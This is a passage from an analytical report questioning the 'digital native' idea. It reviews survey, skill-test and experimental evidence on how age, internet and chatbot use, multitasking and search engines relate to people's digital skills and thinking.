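They did this with regressions, which estimate how closely each factor is related to an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The table gives the standardised coefficients, which put all the factors on one scale. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people who differ by one standard deviation on the factor, a fairly typical difference, tend to differ by 0.20 standard deviations on the outcome. Positive figures under "Being younger" mean that younger people scored higher, and a dash means the relationship was not statistically significant.

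| Outcome | Being younger | Years online | Breadth of use | More education | Being female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of device at home | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.06 | – |
| Going to the internet first | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.38 | – | −0.05 |
| Multitasking | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.28 | – | −0.07 |
| Self-rated skill | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – |
| Checking facts | 0.06 | – | 0.40 | 0.05 | – |
| Training and learning | 0.16 | – | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
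| Following current affairs | −0.05 | – | 0.48 | – | −0.07 |

Youth had its own effect on every measure in the table except following current affairs online, which older people were slightly more likely to do. Breadth of internet use had a larger effect than youth on every measure. Years online had a larger effect than youth on how people rated their own skills, but a smaller effect on the other measures that favoured the young. Helsper and Eynon concluded that generation alone doesn't make someone a digital native, and that the data did not show "unbridgeable differences" between people born before and after a certain date.

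Their conclusion is right, but the result for breadth is partly an artefact. The 12 activities they counted to measure breadth include checking facts, training and current affairs, which are also the outcomes in the last three rows. Anyone who checks facts online gets a point for breadth, so the two are bound to be correlated. The first four rows avoid this problem. Even there, being young might lead people to use the internet for more purposes, in which case holding breadth constant hides part of the effect of youth. It can't hide much, because age and breadth are so weakly correlated.

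Leaving out people who never went online also makes older people as a group look more engaged with the internet than they were. Only 32 per cent of people over 65 used it, and they were probably more interested in it than others their age.

The regressions explain little of the difference between internet users, which is the strongest evidence against a uniform generation. All the factors together, including whether there were children in the household, account for between 21 and 34 per cent of the variation in each outcome, and birth year alone would account for even less.

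### From a generation to a population

Some defenders of the idea responded by narrowing it. In *Born Digital* (2008), the legal scholars John Palfrey and Urs Gasser preferred to call digital natives a population, a group with common characteristics, rather than a generation. They included only advanced users of technology born after 1980. Gallardo-Echenique and colleagues report that Palfrey, Gasser and two others later admitted that "digital native" was an "awkward term" but kept it because parents, teachers and policymakers responded to it.

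Prensky also changed his position, suggesting in 2009 that the distinction between natives and immigrants might no longer be relevant. He began writing instead about "digital wisdom", which involves using technology to enhance what the mind can do. Two years later he complained that many people had taken "digital native" literally when he meant it as a metaphor, a complaint that is hard to reconcile with the certainty of his first essay.

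Palfrey and Gasser's version is compatible with the surveys, which all found that a minority of young people did a great deal with technology. But if only some young people are natives, a teacher can't tell from her pupils' birth years how they learn, and she has no reason to redesign her lessons for all of them. It is also unclear why the definition still has a birth cutoff of 1980. A fifty-year-old programmer who does everything their natives do is neither a native nor an immigrant to Palfrey and Gasser, though Prensky would have called him an immigrant.

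Once birth year is also dropped, the remaining claim is that people who use technology for many purposes differ from people who don't. Helsper and Eynon's data support this. Breadth of use correlated with multitasking (0.40), going to the internet first (0.45) and self-rated skill (0.49). Using the internet widely may have made people more confident, or confident people may have found more uses for it. Either way, a person can become a broad user at fifty, so "native" is the wrong word for such users.

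Bennett and Maton noticed that revised versions of the claim accepted that older people with enough exposure could be skilled, but still assumed that the young were naturally better. Prensky again distinguished between natives and immigrants when he discussed AI in 2024.

### Chatbots from thirteen to sixty-five

The surveys of AI use can answer the same questions, and they cover a better range of ages. The table combines two American surveys. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) report on 1,458 teenagers whom Pew surveyed in autumn 2025. The adult figures come from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026.

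| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Use them to search for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 64% | about 30% | 57% |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 54% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 53% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 20% |

Among Americans, chatbot use hardly changes between the ages of 13 and 49, then falls steeply after 50. The 49-year-olds were in their mid-forties when ChatGPT appeared, which counts against the idea that exposure sets AI natives apart. In Britain in 2007, internet use also fell steeply among people in their late fifties. Someone born in the mid-1950s had not reached the age of the British drop in 2007 but would be well past the age of the American one in 2026. This is weak evidence that the drop depends on how old people are rather than when they were born, because the countries and technologies differ.

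Young adults did take up chatbots first. In 2024, Pew found that 55 per cent of adults under 30 had used one, compared with 41 per cent of people aged 30 to 49. Pew changed its question slightly after that, so the increases aren't exact, but the gap between the two groups shrank from 14 points to 5. Use also nearly doubled among people over 65, from 12 to 23 per cent. Dividing Pew's daily users by its total users shows that about 45 per cent of chatbot users aged 50 to 64 use one every day, almost the same proportion as among users under 30.

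How people use chatbots seems to depend a good deal on how they spend their days. Of the teenagers, 54 per cent had used them for schoolwork, while 41 per cent of employed people under 30 and 43 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 used them for work. The two adult groups were equally likely to make or edit images. The clearest difference between them was in emotional support, which 20 per cent of adults under 30 had sought from a chatbot, compared with 13 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and hardly anyone over 50. Only 12 per cent of teenagers had done so, although they are closer to being AI natives.

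Young people's use of AI may also be levelling off. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 51 per cent used generative AI at least once a week, only four points more than a year earlier. The share of teenagers using it for schoolwork appears to have doubled, from 26 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent in 2025, but the earlier figure covers only ChatGPT and the later one covers any chatbot (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026).

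Definitions of AI use matter even more in surveys of younger children. In March 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and reported that 86 per cent used or interacted with AI. That figure includes both children who read the AI summaries above Google's search results and the 13 per cent who used AI less than once a month. Only 24 per cent used it daily, and 67 per cent had ever used a chatbot. Pew found that 38 per cent of Americans over 65 read AI search summaries, so they would also count as AI users under this broad definition.

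A later survey by the same organisation on AI in children's free time, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 36 per cent of nine-year-olds and 73 per cent of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion. Those who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it, whereas a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment. Only 11 per cent of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". The institute suggests that they may regard it as a tool. An hour on the days they use it is far from the immersion people have in mind when they talk about growing up with AI.

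### Who does their homework with AI

Use varies widely within each age group, which averages don't show. Among the teenagers Pew surveyed, 45 per cent never used chatbots for schoolwork, 23 per cent used them for a little of it, 21 per cent for some, and 10 per cent for all or most. If AI changes how pupils think by doing their schoolwork for them, it should have changed the 10 per cent a lot and the 45 per cent hardly at all.

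According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, teenagers from households with incomes below $30,000 a year were less likely to use chatbots than those from households with $75,000 or more (56 against 66 per cent). But they were nearly three times as likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (20 against 7 per cent). Perhaps richer pupils have parents or tutors to ask instead. From the figures on use alone, a reader might conclude that poorer teenagers are missing out on AI, when more of them rely on it heavily for schoolwork.

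About seven in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots, compared with 58 per cent of white teenagers, and Black teenagers were about twice as likely as the others to have sought emotional support from one. Boys and girls used chatbots at equal rates, and Good Morning America reported that men and women did too, roughly. In the early surveys of digital natives, by contrast, computer games were much more popular with males.

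Common Sense Media found that 56 per cent of children who struggled to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45 per cent of other children.

University students differ as widely in how they use generative AI. For *The New Calculator?* (2025), Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues interviewed 26 undergraduates at two British universities, starting in December 2023. A first-year linguistics student used generative AI every day, while a first-year geography student in the same age group used it less than once a month. The interviews are too few to give percentages, and the students' habits may have changed since. But Simkute and colleagues also cite research by Hellas and others on computer science courses where generative AI was openly available, which found that a few "superusers" accounted for most of the use. Kvavik and Kennedy found the same pattern in earlier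 technology, which most students had but a minority did the most with.

The Pew, Gallup and Common Sense surveys cover only the United States. The South African surveys are a reason not to assume that teenagers elsewhere use AI as Americans do, especially where they can't count on having a computer or a good internet connection.

### What people's answers can't show

All these figures except the superusers' are self-reports or parents' reports about their children. In Pew's survey of teenagers and their parents, 64 per cent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of the parents said their teenager did, so some parents evidently don't know. Teenagers may also forget, fail to notice that a search summary came from AI, or keep quiet about using AI to cheat.

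Even honest answers about how people use a technology would not show how they think. In August 2026 Common Sense Media announced a survey of how teenagers used AI for schoolwork, under the headline *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The teenagers' answers can show which tasks they hand over to AI, but not whether they can still do those tasks alone.

In the organisation's March survey, 16 per cent of children who used AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, as did 28 per cent of those who used AI for homework every day. This difficulty may be a sign of dependence, but children who struggle with schoolwork also use AI more, so some of the 28 per cent may have found homework just as hard before they started using it.

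Questions about ability have a different problem, which is that newcomers may overrate themselves. In 2007, Helsper and Eynon found that 51 per cent of people who had been online for less than six months rated their internet skills as good or excellent, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had been online for between six months and a year. People are unlikely to get worse at using the internet in their second six months. Helsper and Eynon called the early stage a "honeymoon", in which newcomers feel they can do anything until they discover their limits.

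## Skill tests: what students can do, and what they think they can do

The third step in the argument about digital natives is that using a technology makes young people skilled at it. Most of the teenagers in Helsper and Eynon's survey rated their internet skills as good or excellent, but nobody watched them use the internet. To test the claim, researchers have to set tasks on a computer and mark the results. In these tests, young people have generally been better at operating the technology than at judging what they find with it. The big international tests of the same skills with AI are still to come.

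### How the international test works

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of research institutes and government agencies, has run the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) every five years since 2013. It tests students in their eighth year of school, who are mostly 13 or 14. In 2023, more than 130,000 students in 35 education systems took part.

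The students use a computer with a keyboard and mouse. The browser, chat app and presentation editor behave like real ones, but students can't reach the internet, so everyone sees the same pages. *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) describes seven half-hour modules, two of which are randomly assigned to each student. Each module has a story, such as planning a school trip. It begins with short tasks, most taking less than a minute, and ends with a large one, such as making a poster, for which students should leave 10 to 15 minutes.

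The IEA updates the look of the software for each round, because a 14-year-old in 2023 would have been at a disadvantage with the menus of 2013. It also keeps some modules secret and reuses them so it can compare scores over time. Four of the seven modules in 2023 came from earlier rounds.

Scores are on a scale that had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in 2013. The IEA divides the scale into four levels, and Level 2 begins just above 492. A student at the bottom of Level 2 could expect to get about half of its tasks right. Students at Level 2 can find a plainly stated fact on a website, make simple edits to a document and tell paid search results from unpaid ones. Students below Level 2 can carry out simple tasks when told exactly what to do.

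Level 2 is therefore a modest standard. The European Union wants fewer than 15 per cent of eighth-graders to fall short of it by 2030. In 2023, slightly more than half fell short on average across the countries tested.

### A presentation about breathing

The IEA has released one of its older modules, "Breathing", which anyone can try online. In it, the student has to make a presentation that explains breathing to eight- or nine-year-olds.

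Students first have to open a presentation file in a folder that also contains other types of file. On average, 54 per cent managed this. Two tasks later they have to switch to a web browser by clicking on it in the taskbar, which 71 per cent did.

She then looks at websites that might help with the presentation. One of them, OregaLife, sells health supplements. She has to write whether its information is reliable and explain her answer. Markers accepted any of several reasons for doubt, such as that the site cites no sources or independent research, that its only testimonial is anonymous, or that a company has a motive to exaggerate the benefits of what it sells. Only 16 per cent of students gave an acceptable reason.

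The next website is an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Students earned credit for giving a good reason either to trust the page or to doubt it, and 32 per cent did so. Finally, the student makes her slides.

The table shows results from this module and others. The figures come from Fraillon's report and his later briefing, *Digital Natives—Reality or Myth?* (February 2026). A dash means that neither source gives the range.

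| Task in ICILS 2023 | Average success | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Open at least one of two links in a document | 94% | – |
| Download a file from a chat message | 87% | – |
| Open both links | 73% | – |
| Switch to a browser from the taskbar | 71% | 29–85% |
| Find and open a presentation file | 54% | 24–73% |
| Judge an encyclopedia anyone can edit | 32% | 6–72% |
| Describe one way to check that a website is reliable | 24% | 7–52% |
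| Find evidence that two articles differ in bias | 19% | 6–39% |
| Give a reason to doubt a company's website | 16% | 1–50% |
| Describe two ways to check that a website is reliable | 4% | 0–10% |

Students did much better on the first five tasks, which mostly require operational skill, than on the last five, which require evaluative skill. This fits the idea that daily use mostly trains operational skill.

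Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the questions, though. Students could do the operational tasks with a click or two, but they had to explain their judgment of OregaLife in writing. A student who would never buy anything from the site but wrote only that it looked fake presumably got no credit. The questions may also have made students look more careful than they are, because nobody reading a website at home gets a message asking whether it is reliable.

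The operational results aren't especially good either. Nearly half the students couldn't find and open a presentation file, a basic office task. Phones and tablets mostly hide files and folders, so a teenager could use a phone for years without learning to do this. If that is the reason, even operational skill depends on which devices people have used, and "growing up with technology" is too vague to predict it.

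### More computer use, lower scores

Seven countries have comparable results from both 2013 and 2023: Croatia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Norway, Slovakia, Slovenia and South Korea. Fraillon found that the share of students in these countries who said they used computers at school every day rose by 39 percentage points on average. The share who reached Level 2 fell by 11 points, and the fall was statistically significant in six of the seven.

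A similar comparison between 2018 and 2023 covers eight countries and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Daily use rose by 19 points, and the share at Level 2 fell by 5.

These results count against the idea that exposure brings skill, but they have limits. In 2013 students reported how often they used "computers" at school, while in later rounds they reported how often they used information and communications technology, a broader term that could include tablets and phones. The new wording may explain some of the 39-point rise, though this is less of a problem for the rise after 2018. Italy, which is in the shorter comparison, tested its students near the start of the school year in 2018 and near the end in 2023, so the later group had had several more months of teaching.

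The pandemic, which closed schools between the last two rounds, may also have lowered the scores. In the 2019–20 school year, 68 per cent of students were at schools that stopped teaching in person for at least eight weeks, and 65 per cent were at schools that taught online for at least eight weeks. If time at a computer were enough to build these skills, the online teaching should have helped.

Students have been getting worse at other subjects too. The OECD (2026), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, reported that average reading scores in its mostly rich member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores fell by 22 points. ICILS involves a lot of reading and some writing, so weaker readers would probably score lower even if they were as good with computers as earlier students.

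The ICILS results are evidence against the assumption that skill will grow by itself as use increases. Use increased a great deal in all seven countries, and according to the IEA no country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved its score. The results don't show that computers made students less skilled, because scores might have fallen further without them.

The fall at Level 2 also does not show that students have become worse at judging information, because the test covers a broad mixture of skills. In 2023, only 14 per cent of the points were for finding and evaluating information, while 49 per cent were for producing it, for example by laying out slides and posters. Fraillon's briefing gives results for the evaluation tasks only for 2023, so students may have done just as poorly on such tasks ten years earlier.

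ICILS can't compare digital natives with digital immigrants. The students tested in 2013 were born around 1999 and those tested in 2023 around 2009, so Prensky would have called all of them natives. But the study shows how much natives of the same age differ. On the encyclopedia question, 72 per cent of South Korean students earned credit, compared with 6 per cent in Azerbaijan. Students from better-off families scored higher on the whole test, as did students who spoke the language of the test at home.

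The United States has taken part twice, and its average score fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023. About a quarter of its students did not reach even Level 1, according to *U.S. Eighth-Graders’ Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024), a press release from the National Center for Education Statistics. American girls scored 25 points higher than boys. Peggy Carr, who led the agency, said the study raised questions about the "technological savvy" of students known as digital natives.

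She was right to raise them, but the size of the American fall is uncertain. NCES's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives participation rates of 70 per cent in 2018 and 56 per cent in 2023, both well below the 85 per cent the study requires. The students who took part in 2023 may have differed from those in 2018.

### Confident and wrong

The students also rated how well they could judge whether to trust information on the internet. On average, 84 per cent said they could do it at least moderately well.

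This figure and the 24 per cent who could describe one way to check a website measure different things, so the difference between them may not be overconfidence. The 24 per cent depends on how hard a question the IEA wrote. A student might also cope moderately well in daily life by keeping to websites she already knows, without being able to explain how she would check a new one.

Even so, many students must have been overconfident. At least 60 per cent of all students felt moderately able or better at judging online information but could not describe a single way to check where it came from. This minimum assumes that every student who could describe a way to check a website was also among the confident 84 per cent. If some were not, the figure is higher.

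Across countries, though, confidence had some relation to performance. Fraillon sorted 30 countries into three groups of ten by how confident their students were, and students in the more confident groups did slightly better on almost every evaluation task. This compares countries, so it can't show whether the more confident students within a class also did better. A better test of overconfidence would have students answer the OregaLife question and then say whether they thought they had got it right.

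Fraillon suggests that students are confident because they find the basic tasks easy, and that they may also believe their generation has a natural gift for technology. The first explanation is plausible, because someone who never gets stuck has little reason to doubt herself. The second would need evidence about what students believe about their generation, and the briefing has none. It would also help to know how adults rate themselves. If the students' teachers are equally overconfident, the idea of the digital native can't be the cause.

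Judging the reliability of sources is an explicit part of the curriculum in 30 of the 34 countries for which Fraillon has information, and an implicit part in the other four. So the low scores are not simply the result of schools leaving the skill out because they assumed pupils already had it. Some teachers may not cover it even where it is in the curriculum, however, and students told the IEA that they learned about internet-related topics more often outside school than in it.

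Self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for tests. The teenagers in Helsper and Eynon's survey rated their own internet skills much higher than middle-aged people rated theirs. That might reflect a real difference in skill, in confidence, or in what people understood by "skills". Finding out which required giving young and old people the same tasks.

### Young and old at the same tasks

Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, measured people's internet skills in a series of tests around 2010. They gave people of different ages assignments to complete online and recorded the problems they had. They distinguished four types of skill. Operational skills are for using the browser and its buttons, and formal skills are for navigating websites without getting lost. Information skills are for finding, selecting and evaluating information. Strategic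 skills are for using that information to reach a goal, such as choosing the best of several options.

*Internet skill-related problems in accessing online health information and services* describes one of these tests, which gave nine health-related assignments to each of 88 people picked at random from a telephone book, in equal groups by sex, age and education. Older people and less educated people had more operational and formal problems, but people in general had many problems, especially with information and strategic skills. So adults might well also have done badly on the OregaLife question.

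The other tests had similar results. Van Deursen and van Dijk's *Using the Internet* reports that younger people had far fewer operational and formal problems than older people, but no fewer problems with information or strategy. Their *Internet skills and the digital divide* found that education mattered for all four skills, while age mattered only for the operational and formal ones.

Prensky was partly right. Around 2010, older people did find it harder to use a browser and navigate a website, much as his image of an immigrant's accent implies. But young people had no such advantage in finding good information and using it. Education predicted how well people did those tasks better than age did.

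Older people may even have had an advantage in some skills. *Rethinking Internet skills* (van Deursen, van Dijk and Peters, 2011) analysed three large performance tests together and divided the skills into "medium-related" (operational and formal) and "content-related" (information and strategic). Older participants tended to have lower medium-related skills and higher content-related skills, but their trouble with the medium held them back.

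This and the finding that age made no difference to information skills can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For example, a woman of sixty might quickly recognise a dubious health website but choose the wrong menu options on her way to a good one, while a man of twenty reaches every page easily but believes too much of what he reads. They might complete the same number of assignments, but she would have completed more if she had been as good with the menus as he was.

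The Dutch tests are more than fifteen years old. People who were 45 then are over 60 now, and many of them have used computers at work ever since, so today's sixty-year-olds probably have less trouble with menus than those in the study did.

Children don't seem to pick up the harder skills early. Van Deursen, Görzig and colleagues (2014), in *Primary School Children's Internet Skills*, tested Dutch pupils on the same four skills. The children were good enough at the operational and formal skills but not at the other two, so they could use the internet but were not yet well equipped to benefit from much of what it offers.

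The OECD's survey of adult skills, known as PIAAC, is more favourable to the young. In its first round, in the early 2010s, adults aged 16 to 65 worked on practical problems using simulated email, websites and spreadsheets. Young adults did much better than people close to retirement. This is good evidence, from a test rather than self-ratings, that they were more capable with computers at the time. But people who can't sort emails into folders fail such problems however good their judgement is, so the result doesn't conflict with the Dutch ones. A single round also can't show whether the advantage came from being young or from being born more recently.

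### Testing people on AI

The 2023 ICILS test had no chatbot tasks. The IEA had already sent it to the participating countries when ChatGPT came out, as *IEA Insider 2025* notes. The test results are about students who search for websites and then have to decide which to believe.

Chatbots might narrow the gap between young and old if older people's main difficulty was operating the computer. Typing or speaking a question is much easier than finding a file or navigating a badly designed government website. Users still have to judge the answer, and young people were no better at that in tests of an older technology. This is a guess based on those tests, and it ignores prompt writing, at which experienced users of any age may do better.

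A chatbot's answer may also be harder to judge than a website. The clues that something was wrong with OregaLife were a product for sale, an anonymous testimonial and a lack of sources. A chatbot could repeat the same company's claims in a neutral paragraph with nothing for sale beside it. Unless it gives its sources, the reader can't look into who made the claims and why, and has to check the claims directly.

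Research on students so far suggests the same split between operating and evaluating. *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?* (Lee and Yu, 2026) cites two recent studies in which students could generally use generative AI for academic work but had difficulty evaluating what it produced.

In Lee and Yu's study, 44 students at two American universities used a chatbot for a course project. Whenever it made a suggestion, they had to decide whether to accept or adapt it and write down why. They gave many sensible reasons, based on whether a suggestion was accurate, complete, suited to their particular class or practical to carry out. So these students could evaluate AI's suggestions when the software required it. Most were master's students in instructional technology, who should be better at this than most people. Lee and Yu analysed the students' reasons but did not judge whether their decisions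 were right, so the study can't show how often students miss a mistake when nothing prompts them to look for one. It also did not compare age groups.

The OECD tested many more students, about 760,000 in 91 countries and economies in the 2025 PISA tests, but its published results cover school subjects rather than skill with AI. Students who said they did not use AI to draft text for writing assignments scored higher than those who said they did. Among frequent users, those who used AI to help them learn and had been taught how to assess its output tended to do better than those without such guidance.

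Neither result shows what caused the difference. Weaker students may turn to AI because they find writing hard, and Common Sense Media's survey found that children who struggle to focus use it more for schoolwork. Schools that teach pupils to assess AI may also teach reading and science well. But the results don't support the idea that using AI a lot, by itself, makes students more capable.

PISA 2025 also included a new test of learning with digital tools. Almost two-thirds of students in OECD countries reached the relevant standard in solving problems by computational methods, such as breaking a problem into small steps. Only half both reached that standard and had basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. The OECD plans to publish the full results in May 2027.

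PISA 2029 will include a test of AI skill. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test, called Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy, will cover. It lists five abilities: using media and AI tools, analysing and evaluating content, taking part and collaborating online, creating content, and acting ethically and responsibly. The test combines media and AI because someone who understands how AI works may still be unable to judge the slant of what it writes, while someone trained only to judge newspapers may not notice how AI selects what she reads.

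Students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. In the draft's example task, a student gets instructions in a chat window, opens a website with a news story to analyse, and searches for other pages to compare. This task is closer than the OregaLife question to how a careful person checks a story, because the student can leave the page and see what others have written.

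The OECD published the main results of PISA 2025 in September 2026. If it keeps to the same timetable, the first results of the 2029 round should appear around September 2030, and the full results on media and AI perhaps in spring 2031. The next round of ICILS is due in 2028. The last round's results came out in November of the following year, so the 2028 results may arrive before PISA's, in late 2029.

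ICILS 2028 could be particularly useful because its results can be compared with scores from before chatbots. Its students, born around 2014, will have been about eight when ChatGPT appeared, while those tested in 2023 were about 13. If the new students do much better or worse at judging websites, AI will be one possible explanation, along with other changes in schools since 2023. PISA's test of media and AI literacy is new, so it will have no earlier scores for comparison. Neither study tests adults, so if 15-year-olds do badly at judging a chatbot's answers in 2029, PISA won't show whether their teachers would have done better.

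## Experiments: what multitasking, search engines and chatbots do to thinking

Surveys and skill tests can't show whether a technology has changed how people think. Researchers have to measure attention, memory or reasoning directly, preferably when people can't use the technology. Psychologists have done this for two habits associated with digital natives, multitasking and looking everything up online. More recently, researchers have done it for chatbots, often with a better method, because they can randomly assign who gets the chatbot.

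### The cost of switching

Prensky thought digital natives were good at doing several things at once. Teenagers in Helsper and Eynon's survey multitasked more than middle-aged people, but the survey could not show whether they did it well.

Much of what people call multitasking is switching between tasks. A student who writes an essay while messaging a friend writes half a sentence, reads a message, answers it and then tries to remember how the sentence was going to end. Psychologists study this with simpler tasks. In one, a digit and a letter appear together on a screen, with an instruction to attend to one of them. The person says whether the digit is odd or even, or whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant. The instruction sometimes stays the same from one pair to the next and sometimes changes.

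People are usually slower and make more mistakes when it changes, as Abrahamse, Parry and le Roux (2026), in *Media-multitasking and attentional control*, explain. The difference is called the switch cost:

switch cost = average time after a change of task − average time after no change

Someone who takes 0.9 seconds to respond after switching tasks and 0.7 seconds otherwise has a switch cost of 0.2 seconds. Going back to an essay presumably adds more time, since there is more to remember.

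Abrahamse and colleagues report broad agreement that people do worse at their main task while using several media at once. The International Baccalaureate's *Impacts of technology use on adolescent learning* describes similar evidence that multitasking predicts poorer reading comprehension, even after researchers account for differences in attention.

But we can't tell from these drops in performance what years of multitasking do to a person. Practice might make people better at switching, which would support Prensky, or people who respond to every interruption might gradually lose the ability to ignore one.

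### Heavy and light multitaskers

The best-known attempt to find out was *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, a Stanford University study by Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009). The researchers asked students how often they used each of 12 kinds of media, such as television and email, while using each of the others. According to an Associated Press report, *Folks who multitask the most aren't so good at it, study says* (Schmid, 2009), 262 undergraduates took part. The researchers then tested students who multitasked much more or much less than average, in groups of 15 to 22.

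The table shows four of the tasks. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.96 means that a randomly chosen heavy multitasker would do worse than a randomly chosen light one about 75 per cent of the time. A d of 0 would make it 50 per cent.

| Task | Where heavy multitaskers did worse | d |
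|---|---|---|
| Notice whether a red rectangle has moved, ignoring blue ones | Accuracy fell as the number of blue rectangles grew | 0.68 |
| Say whether a letter matches the one shown two or three letters ago | More false alarms when they had to remember further back | 0.84 |
| Respond to a letter according to an earlier one, ignoring those in between | Slower, but only when there were letters to ignore | 1.19 |
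| Switch between judging digits and letters | Larger switch cost | 0.96 |

The researchers had set out to find what heavy multitaskers were good at. "We kept looking for what they're better at, and we didn't find it," Ophir said in Stanford News' *Media multitaskers pay mental price, Stanford study shows* (2009). Heavy multitaskers were not always worse, though, and remembered about as many red rectangles as light multitaskers did when there were no blue ones to ignore.

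The press release opened by warning multitaskers that "your brain may be in trouble". Near the end, it acknowledged that the researchers didn't yet know whether multitasking had harmed concentration or whether people who concentrated badly were more likely to multitask. Clifford Nass, one of the researchers, told the Associated Press that "the more media people use, the worse they are at using any media". His team had tested people on rectangles, letters and digits, but not on how well they used media.

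The study also compared students of the same generation with one another. Even if multitasking had damaged the heavy multitaskers' attention, the light multitaskers had avoided that damage.

### A smaller effect

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, repeated the experiments twice, using the Stanford team's own software. They picked seven findings that supported the original conclusion and tested each one in both studies. If the effects had been as large as the Stanford team reported, about 11 of the 14 tests should have succeeded, but only 5 did. The replications were small, with 23 people in the first and 30 in the second, so they could easily have missed a weaker effect. Most of the differences were still in the same direction as in the original experiments.

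They therefore combined their results with other researchers' in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Of the 39 results, heavy multitaskers were more distractible in 25, light multitaskers were more distractible in 11, and 3 showed no difference. The average d was 0.17. At that size, a randomly chosen heavy multitasker would have about a 55 per cent chance of being more distractible than a randomly chosen light one.

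Even that may be too high, because small studies with large effects were common in the meta-analysis, while small studies with no effect or the opposite effect were scarce. This pattern would appear if researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. When Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein corrected for it in two ways, d fell to between 0.01 and 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Such corrections are rough, but even the uncorrected effect is so small that a study would need 428 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

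A larger meta-analysis, Parry and le Roux's *“Cognitive control in media multitaskers” ten years on* (2021), combined 118 measurements and found a small overall association between multitasking and poorer control of attention. Parry and le Roux concluded that researchers were "no closer to understanding" the subject than in 2009. According to The Conversation's *Your phone and your brain*, the association appeared when people described their own lapses of attention but not in laboratory tasks. Heavy multitaskers may just be more aware of being distracted. Or they may be able to concentrate for a quarter of an hour in a laboratory but not do so at home, in which case the laboratory tasks would miss a real problem. The International Baccalaureate's report, citing a 2023 meta-analysis, still describes the link between multitasking and poorer control of attention as consistent.

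Studies disagree on whether heavy media multitaskers are better or worse at switching between tasks, the skill they practise most. *Predicting attention shifting abilities from self-reported media multitasking* (Elbe and colleagues, 2019) found that people who multitasked more had smaller switch costs. *High and Low Media Multitaskers Differ on Cued But Not Voluntary Task Switching* (Colvett, Bales and Jennings, 2025) found the same, but only when the experimenters decided when people should switch. When people chose for themselves, heavy and light multitaskers did equally well. *Investigating the relationship between media multitasking and executive function* wrongly lists Elbe's study among those that found larger switch costs.

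The questionnaire may be partly to blame. It measures the share of media time people spend multitasking rather than the number of hours. Someone who watches television with a laptop open for one hour a day can get the same score as someone who does it for sixteen. If hours of practice change the brain, as Prensky argued, the share is the wrong thing to measure.

Nearly all these studies also test people only once, so they can't show what causes what. Abrahamse and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable answer about lasting effects. After 17 years of research, the evidence establishes neither a new talent nor a new kind of damage.

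### "No such thing as a digital native"

Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017) argued in *The myths of the digital native and the multitasker* that nobody is skilled with information merely because they have never known a world without digital technology. They also argued that the ability to multitask "does not exist", and that lessons designed around this supposed ability make learning harder.

The claim that multitasking "does not exist" is much more reasonable when both tasks require thought, such as following a lecture and answering email. It is too strong if it means that nobody can do two things at once, since people can walk and talk. The advice to teachers doesn't depend on the disputed Stanford result. If reading messages during a lesson makes students understand less of the lesson, teachers have a reason to discourage it, whether or not it does students lasting harm.

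Prensky still defended the term. He told Inside Higher Ed that "digital native" was a powerful metaphor that had lasted because it worked, and he objected to people still debating his original article. Wendy Drexler, an education researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the argument over whether digital natives existed might be a "red herring". She was more interested in how teaching should change when information is instantly available but hard to evaluate. Her question is a better one for schools, and it applies whether or not digital natives exist.

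### Remembering where to look

Search engines raised a similar worry about memory. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments on what people remember when they expect a computer to store the information.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer difficult trivia questions, participants had to name the colours of words they were shown. People tend to be slower at this when a word's meaning is on their mind. The participants were slower with words related to computers, which suggested that not knowing an answer had made them think of looking it up.

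The other experiments tested memory. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. These findings became known as the Google effect, though no one in the experiments had to use Google to find anything.

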